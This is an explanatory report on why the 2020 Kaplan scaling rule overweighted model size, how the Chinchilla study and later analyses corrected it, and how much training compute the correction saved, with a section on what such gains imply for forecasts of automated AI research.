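# The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla Correction: Were Its Compute Savings a One-Off Algorithmic Gain?

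## Training compute, scaling laws and the returns to research

The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction is a 2022 change in how developers of large language models divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. Under an earlier rule, from 2020, they put most of any extra budget into size. Under the newer one, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, they increase both in about equal proportion. The change saved computation without a new architecture. Forecasters use the past pace of such savings to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. That argument uses a few quantities from machine learning and one equation from economics.

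### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

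Loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. To make a prediction for one token, a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

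C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The approximation leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating each token to the others in a long passage, and it applies to dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with an operation-by-operation count for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

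### The loss formula and the fixed budget

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the scale of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Most sentences have several reasonable continuations, so even perfect prediction leaves some uncertainty, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, because a network with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor, however well it is trained. The third is the penalty for finite training, because the network is trained on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. The second and third terms add up to the reducible loss.

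The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

A developer with unlimited compute would raise both. With a fixed budget, C ≈ 6ND means that D = C/(6N), so each doubling of the model halves the text it can learn from. Here is what the formula gives for four ways of spending the same 1.2 × 10^20 operations:

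| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 200 billion | 0.774 | 0.281 | 2.746 |
| 0.7 billion | 28.6 billion | 0.400 | 0.485 | 2.575 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.162 | 1.021 | 2.873 |

The smallest model has plenty of text but too little capacity to use it, while the largest has too little text to train on. Loss is lowest at a size in between, where the reduction from making the model slightly larger is exactly offset by the increase from training it on less text. In the formula, this is where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. This split of compute between model size and text is the compute-optimal allocation.

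For a compute budget C, the best parameter count N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and the best number of training tokens D grows as C to the power α/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated these exponents at 0.46 and 0.54, which are nearly equal because α and β are close to each other. The corresponding exponents in the 2020 Kaplan rule were 0.73 and 0.27.

The table is only an illustration. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the formula fits runs below about 10^21 operations less closely than larger ones, and another of their methods puts the best split for this budget at about 20 tokens per parameter, where the formula gives about 41. The predicted loss also changes very little near the optimum, differing by 0.005 between the second and third rows, so only a large error in the split wastes much compute.

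### Compute-equivalent gain

A fall in loss from 2.87 to 2.58 is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers translate improvements into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define a measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. They devised the measure for techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but it works for training methods too.

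Suppose a developer always trains on 0.2 tokens per parameter, as in the last row of the table. With 1.2 × 10^20 operations, this recipe reaches a loss of 2.873, while the best split reaches 2.575. Reaching 2.575 at 0.2 tokens per parameter would take about 9 × 10^20 operations, 7.5 times as many, so the compute-equivalent gain from switching to the best split is 7.5. The research group Epoch AI describes effective compute as this gain multiplied by the training compute. A developer who switches still uses 1.2 × 10^20 operations, but has an effective compute of about 9 × 10^20 relative to the old recipe.

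In the other direction, the best split needs only about 1.8 × 10^19 operations to match the lopsided recipe's 2.873, a 6.6-fold saving. The two figures differ because the advantage grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the single multiplier with a gain function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f is 6.6 at 1.2 × 10^20 operations and 7.5 at 9 × 10^20. A constant gain is easier to estimate from historical records, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use one in the main model of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where each year multiplies a developer's "effective" parameters and tokens by fixed factors.

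Any such gain is measured against an older method, the reference algorithm, and depends on what counts as part of a method. In their procedure, Davidson and colleagues assume that developers train both models compute-optimally. Taken literally, this means that a better split between model size and data would never count as a gain, because the old model would already have the best split. It does count for Gundlach and colleagues, who include the split in their definition of a training algorithm, alongside architectures, optimizers and learning-rate schedules.

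### Research effort and the returns parameter

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into gains of this sort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take it from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who used it for the productivity of whole economies. With S for the level of software efficiency and I for research effort, it reads

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−b)

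where θ is a constant. (Economists usually write b as β, which in the loss formula means something else.) The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, an effect that economists call stepping on toes. The exponent b describes how past success affects the next step. When b is positive, progress gets harder as efficiency rises, and a field that keeps its research effort constant slows down.

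For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/b, which under steady growth equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, r would be 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two versions agree under steady exponential growth, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as effort itself.

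The ratio is hard to measure because research effort is hard to count. For chess programs, an example Erdil and colleagues discuss, effort could mean the number of people working on the leading engines or the number working on game-playing software worldwide. In a young field, the narrower count often grows much faster. Erdil and colleagues also report that in many practical cases, no available measure of effort fits the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

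The value r = 1 matters if AI systems take over the research. With a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for I makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−b), which rises as software improves if λ > b, that is, if r > 1.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it lasts two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it lasts a month and a half, and later ones are shorter still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the papers needed grow less than twofold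 with each doubling, because the workforce grows exactly twofold. If the papers needed also grow exactly twofold, every doubling takes two months.

Forecasters call a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion. In the toy version, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, which nobody proposes as a forecast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a ceiling on how good software can get and let r fall to zero as software approaches it. In their model, research also needs compute for experiments, and because that compute stays fixed, extra automated researchers add less than they otherwise would, which lowers r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r leaves out a second requirement. Making automated researchers more efficient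 is not enough if they still can't do some research tasks, so the range of tasks that AI can do must also expand fast enough. The returns on both efficiency and the range of tasks have to exceed 1.

Another mismatch is that the loop depends on the compute needed to run AI systems, whereas the usual evidence, compute-equivalent gain in training, measures savings in the compute needed to produce them. Forecasters often use training savings as a proxy for savings in running the systems, but the two don't necessarily change together.

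### Fishing out

The usual explanation for a positive b is fishing out, the hypothesis that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further gain takes more effort. Discoveries can also make later discoveries easier, and b measures the net effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress has required ever more research. Tadepalli applies the idea to AI and lists the correction of the balance between model size and training data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

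Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, from past gains, which they treat as a sample of what research effort produces. The 2022 correction is an unusual case. The compute it saved depended on how wrong the earlier rule was, and developers who have fixed the split between model size and training data cannot gain that saving again. However, developers who followed the 2020 rule did not know it was mistaken, and current training recipes may contain other mistakes that nobody has noticed. It is therefore unclear whether past gains from correcting a mistake should inform expectations of future gains.

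## How the 2020 rule for splitting compute went wrong and was corrected

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their rule for dividing a training budget in January 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the study with larger models and got a very different answer. Nobody established why until 2024. The causes were details of counting and tuning that distort results for small models, and so change the slope of any trend line that runs from small models to large ones.

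### The derivation of the 2020 rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates, each an adjustment of all the parameters after the model processed a batch of text. A batch usually held about half a million tokens.

A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter count, N, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend line. They also left out the compute of the output layer, which turns the network's final result into a score for each token.

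Their loss formula contained the number of updates, S, where the later Chinchilla formula has the number of tokens:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are fitted constants, and S is the number of updates a run would need with very large batches. The second exponent is about ten times the first, so more updates soon stop helping much, while more parameters keep lowering the loss slowly. The best use of a compute budget is then to train a large model and stop early, when its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

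The number of tokens is the number of updates times the batch size, so the rule also needs a batch size. Batches can grow to a critical size before the extra tokens in them start to go to waste, and this critical size rises as the loss falls, roughly as L^(−4.8). The rest is arithmetic on exponents:

1. The best model size, read from the training curves, grows as C^0.73.
2. The loss at the best size falls as C^(−0.05), so the critical batch size grows as C^0.24.
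3. Compute is proportional to model size times batch size times updates, so the three exponents add up to 1. That leaves C^0.03 for the number of updates.
4. Tokens are batch size times updates, so D grows as C^0.27.

As a check, Kaplan and colleagues minimized their loss formula for a fixed budget and got an exponent of 0.71 for N, close to the 0.73 from the curves.

With ten times the compute, a developer who followed these exponents would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times as large but the text only 6.5 times as long, so tokens per parameter would fall 24-fold. If the model and the text grew equally, each would be about 32 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

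The 2020 rule itself corrected an earlier training practice. Researchers had usually trained a model until its loss nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped much earlier, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed an inconsistency in their results. A model trained on too little text overfits, meaning it fits its training text at the expense of predicting new text. Their analysis of overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent in the rule, to keep pace with the recommended model sizes. The trends would intersect at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They inferred that their laws must fail at or before that point, and conjectured that it might mark the best performance transformers can reach.

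### Larger models, the same amount of text

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, credit the rule with influencing the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. Two of the largest that followed were DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia. Here they are beside Chinchilla, with compute from the 6ND approximation:

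| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Compute nearly tripled from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, and all of the increase went into parameters. But these developers did not follow the 2020 formula exactly. Extrapolated to Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives a model of about 480 billion parameters trained on only 200 billion tokens, which favors parameters more heavily than the split DeepMind chose.

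### Three estimates of the best split

Most of the 400-odd models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways.

In one method, they used whole training curves. They trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a line through the model sizes of those runs. The best N and D both grew as C^0.50.

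For a more direct comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each. They then found the model size with the lowest final loss at each budget, which gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. When they repeated this on other data, the exponent for N was 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

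Finally, they fitted their three-term loss formula to the final losses from both sets of runs, which gave the exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 mentioned earlier.

All three methods gave an exponent for N far below 0.73, but they disagreed on the best model size for a given budget. For Gopher's compute, the training curves gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, while the formula gave 40 billion parameters.

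Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules against each other at a budget of 10^21 operations. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's team trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two sizes differ only 1.6-fold at this budget but about sevenfold at Gopher's, so a researcher who ran only small experiments would have had little reason to notice the error.

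### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues ran their large-scale test on a single model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. They describe the two compute budgets as equal. The 6ND approximation gives Chinchilla 5.88 × 10^23 operations, 17% more than Gopher, but DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher range from 5.76 to 6.3 × 10^23, so the budgets are close.

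| Test (percent correct) | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, harder reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall with five examples | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2 | 80.8 |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also had a lower loss on every part of The Pile, a large collection of texts. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla had seen more text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

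Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from improvements other than the new split of compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not measure how much. DeepMind also switched Chinchilla to a newer optimizer, the procedure that computes each update, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla also had a slightly different vocabulary and mix of texts.

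These changes probably do not explain most of the result. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on three of four common-sense tests, although that model had more than seven times as many parameters and used about 1.5 times the compute. The Gopher and Chinchilla runs are good evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for Gopher's budget, but they do not show whether 40 billion or 100 billion would have done better than Chinchilla's 70 billion. To estimate the optimum, Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from runs with budgets about 200 times smaller.

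### Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. This decay reduces the loss towards the end of a run.

Kaplan and colleagues used one long learning-rate schedule for all their models and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs, though the learning rate was still high at those points. A short run with its own complete decay would have reached a lower loss. Their method therefore made short training look worse than it was, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

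They showed that a schedule more than 25% too long raises the loss, but, as Porian and colleagues point out, they did not show that it changes the best split between model size and data. The explanation spread anyway, and a 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still traces the mistake to readings from models that had not finished training.

### The uncounted parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause in the two published papers. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their parameter counts, and their models were small enough for the omission to matter.

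The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the network is wide. The table therefore grows in proportion to the network's width. The rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width, because developers usually make wider networks deeper as well. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the sizes of the models in the Chinchilla study:

total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

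where N′ is the number of non-embedding parameters. A network with 1 million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embedding table. At 10 million the two parts are about equal, and at 1 billion the table is less than 5% of the total.

Leaving out the embedding table understates the compute that small models use. A tiny model then appears able to train on far more text than the budget really allows, so the estimated optimal model size is too small at small budgets. The omission hardly matters for large models, so the estimates are roughly correct at large budgets. A line fitted through these estimates is therefore too steep, which makes its slope, the exponent for N, too large.

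To measure the effect, Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla loss formula in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with constants from a later refit. The same formula gives about 0.5 when all parameters are counted, so Kaplan and colleagues' conventions are enough to raise the exponent close to the 0.73 they reported.

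They then trained five tiny models, with between 0.8 and 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they counted only non-embedding parameters. They also tested Hoffmann and colleagues' learning-rate explanation by replacing the single decay schedule per model with several runs of different lengths, each with its own decay. The exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the explanation predicts a fall. Both the change and the models are small, but the result doesn't support the explanation.

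### Closing the gap step by step

Porian and colleagues took the experimental route. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They began with a close imitation of Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then changed one thing at a time. They used two datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, and obtained these exponents for N:

| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
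|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output-layer compute included | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The last column gives the range of best ratios across all the budgets tested. The best ratio varied greatly with the budget under the 2020 setup but was almost constant after all the corrections, as the Chinchilla rule implies.

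The starting exponent is above the published 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted that figure. Their raw runs, all with the same batch size, gave 0.88. They knew this batch size was inefficient for some runs, so they estimated the results with better batch sizes, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

The biggest correction was to include the output layer in the compute count. Leaving it out had made the count about 90% too low for the smallest models in the experiment and about 10% too low for the largest.

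The next correction was to the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, in every run. For small models, that was at least as much text as the whole run should have used. These models needed extra tokens just to finish the warmup, so the best use of a small budget seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of text. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens for each model equal to its number of parameters.

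The remaining problem was that the same optimizer settings do not suit every model size. With batches of half a million tokens, a small model on a small budget gets only a few hundred updates. For each model size, Porian and colleagues separately chose the batch size, the learning rate, and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages over past updates. Their smallest model's batches became less than a tenth as large, and its learning rate about four times as high.

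Learning rate decay made little difference to the split. Matching the decay schedule to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay did lower the loss, by more at larger budgets, so developers have good reason to use it. But it improved models of different sizes in much the same way and barely changed which size was best.

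The final step may be circular, because Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they were trying to recover. This could have favored that ratio. They argue that the effect is small, partly because the original settings already suited small models trained for longer, so tuning specifically for those runs would have gained little.

### Where the two explanations differ

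Both studies support the Chinchilla exponents. They find that counting was the largest single cause of the discrepancy, that learning-rate decay was not the main cause, and that the learning rate needs tuning for each model size. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, using the same learning rate for every size raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

Pearce and Song attribute essentially all of the gap to counting. But in Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments, counting accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34, and warmup for another 0.10.

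Part of the difference comes from the starting point. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, which already accounted for the batch-size problem. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimizer but restored the 2020 compute count and warmup, they got 0.717, so those two faults together are enough to explain the published exponent.

The range of model sizes probably matters as well. Pearce and Song's simulation goes down to 790 non-embedding parameters, far below Porian and colleagues' smallest model, and at that size almost the whole network is embedding table. The simulation also has no warmup, so it could not have revealed the warmup problem. Pearce and Song regard the two sets of findings as complementary. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on warmup, because they varied it directly in models of realistic size.

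All of these faults have less effect at larger scale. In a large enough model, the output layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup is a small part of the run, and the exact optimizer settings matter less. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided much of the trouble by training larger models.

Still, researchers in 2020 could in principle have found the right exponent without larger models or more compute. Porian and colleagues' experiments took about 3 × 10^21 operations in total, roughly 0.5% of Chinchilla's training compute, and the main ones were about the same scale as Kaplan and colleagues'. But Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing what answer to expect.

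### An error in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper also contained a mistake, in the fit of the loss formula. Signs of it were visible in 2022. The formula gave a much smaller optimal model size for Gopher's budget than the training curves did, and the reported uncertainty range for its exponent for N was only 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a scatter plot in the paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's color. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five outliers with very little text for their size and fitted the formula again:

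| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Exponent for N | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Two things had gone wrong. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless, but D is so large that the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. (Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file.)

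The more serious fault was in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. This made the quantity they were minimizing so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as they later confirmed. The program also stopped early when they estimated the uncertainty, so the constants barely changed from one resampling of the data to the next. Justifying the resulting narrow range would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

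Some constants in the new fit are imprecise. The standard error of B is more than half of B itself, because many combinations of B and β fit the data about equally well. The exponent for N is much more precise, and both it and the best ratio now agree with the other two methods. The refit strengthens the Chinchilla rule, because the one method that had disagreed with Chinchilla's own proportions now agrees with them.

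For the earlier example's budget of 1.2 × 10^20 operations, the published constants give an optimum of about 41 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 23, with 0.94 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens. For Chinchilla's budget, the corrected constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to the model DeepMind built.

The corrected formula also shows that Gopher was held back more by its limited data than by its size. Its size penalty is 0.050 and its data penalty is 0.132, while Chinchilla's are 0.082 and 0.075. With Chinchilla, DeepMind accepted a somewhat larger size penalty in exchange for a much smaller data penalty. Any estimate of how much compute this saved depends on which constants are used in the formula.

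The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and training methods, so it isn't always twenty. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers at DeepSeek found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text. Porian and colleagues used one of the datasets DeepSeek had used and found an exponent much closer to Chinchilla's; they suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. Twenty tokens per parameter remains a common default in research. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) use it in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* to compare optimizers on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and they include the output layer when counting compute.

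## How much compute the correction saved

Estimates of the compute saved are based on the loss formula rather than matched training runs, because some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from other improvements. They range from 1.6-fold to more than tenfold, mainly because they use different baselines for the old way of training and different constants in the formula.

### The gain function

Gundlach and colleagues derive a gain function, M(C), for the switch. They assume that the Chinchilla formula gives every model's true loss. Under this assumption, a developer who follows the 2020 rule uses the same kind of network and text as everyone else but chooses a worse combination of N and D.

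The derivation starts with the loss under the old rule. Gundlach and colleagues took a trend from Kaplan and colleagues' paper, converted its units and got

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, this split leaves a reducible loss of

R = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

The first term is the size penalty, with exponent 0.34 × 0.73, and the second is the data penalty, with exponent 0.28 × 0.27.

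The next step is to find how much compute the best split needs to reach the same loss. Under the best split both penalties fall at the same rate, as C^(−0.154), so their sum is a single power law. Solving it for compute gives

C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.512

Dividing the old rule's compute by this gives the gain:

M(C) = C/C_best = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

With a budget of 10^23 operations, the 2020 rule gives a model of 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.056 and its data penalty is 0.371, for a reducible loss of 0.427. The best split reaches the same loss with 1.4 × 10^22 operations, 7.3 times less compute, by training a model of 6 billion parameters on about 380 billion tokens.

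| Compute | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Compute the best split needs | M(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 8.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.5 × 10^21 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 75 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 7.3 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 797 billion | 120 billion | 4.1 × 10^22 | 14.1 |

The two rules agree at about 5.5 × 10^18 operations, where M is exactly 1. Below that, the 2020 rule gives models that are too small, and M rises again, to about 1.5 at 10^17 operations. That point of agreement is within the range of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so their rule was nearly right for the models they trained.

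### The choice of constants

M is very sensitive to the fit because the formula raises the reducible loss to the power 6.5, so a 1% error in R causes an error of almost 7% in the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues used the constants printed in 2022, which came from the faulty fit. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the gains at the four budgets in the table fall to 1.1, 2.4, 3.9 and 6.5.

The fall has two causes. First, the best size for Gopher's budget is 72 billion parameters under the corrected constants, up from 32 billion under the printed ones, so the 2020 rule's 797-billion-parameter model is 11 times too large rather than 25. Second, loss falls faster with compute in the corrected fit, so it takes less compute to make up for a given excess of loss, and the exponent in the gain formula drops from 6.5 to 5.6.

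Simply rounding Hoffmann and colleagues' constants raises the gain at Gopher's budget from 10.5 to 14.1. Most of the difference comes from rounding the data exponent.

### The choice of baseline

M(C) measures the saving for a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly, but Gopher's developers chose a smaller model and more text than the rule recommended. The best split between model size and training text could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about a quarter of its compute using the printed constants, or half using the corrected ones.

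Even the rule can be read in more than one way. Gundlach and colleagues' version gives 7.7 billion parameters for a budget of 10^21 operations, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues got 4.68 billion from the same 2020 paper. Extrapolated to Gopher's budget, the two readings differ by more than 300 billion parameters, and the choice between them changes the gain by a factor of about two.

| Old practice, at Gopher's scale | Printed constants | Same constants before rounding | Corrected constants |
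|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule as read by Gundlach and colleagues (797 billion parameters) | 14.1 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| 2020 rule as read by Hoffmann and colleagues (about 480 billion) | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Gopher as DeepMind trained it (280 billion) | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The first two rows use DeepMind's count of 5.76 × 10^23 operations for Gopher. The last row uses 6ND, which gives 5.04 × 10^23, to match the definition of compute in the loss formula. Using 6ND throughout would lower the top row slightly, to 13.4 with the printed constants and 6.3 with the corrected ones.

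The range from 2.0 to 14.1 is for one model at one scale. The best estimate of the compute DeepMind could have saved on Gopher is near the low end, because the corrected constants fit the data better and Gopher's actual split between parameters and training data is documented. The 14.1 figure relies on a faulty fit and a model that was never trained.

The same calculation works for other large models from before the correction. Ho and colleagues say that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was probably trained before the new rule was known, and they give its ratio as 1.44 tokens per parameter.

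| Model | Compute (6ND) | Gain, printed constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

PaLM used the most compute of the four models but wasted a smaller share of it than Gopher or Megatron-Turing NLG. The largest share was wasted by Megatron-Turing NLG, which was trained on only about half a token of text per parameter.

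### Why the gain grows with scale

The cost of a wrong model size rises slowly at first and then steeply. On the corrected constants, a model twice the best size for its budget uses 19% more compute than it needed to. A model four times too large uses 1.9 times as much, and a model ten times too large uses 5.7 times as much. For a model k times the best size, a good approximation when k is not too large is

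ln(gain) ≈ ½ × (α + β) × (ln k)²

Under the 2020 rule, model size grows as C^0.73, while the best size grows as roughly C^0.51, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies k by 1.65. The logarithm of the gain rises as the square of ln k, so the gain is only 1.1 at 10^20 operations, where the rule's model is less than twice the best size, but 6.5 at Gopher's budget.

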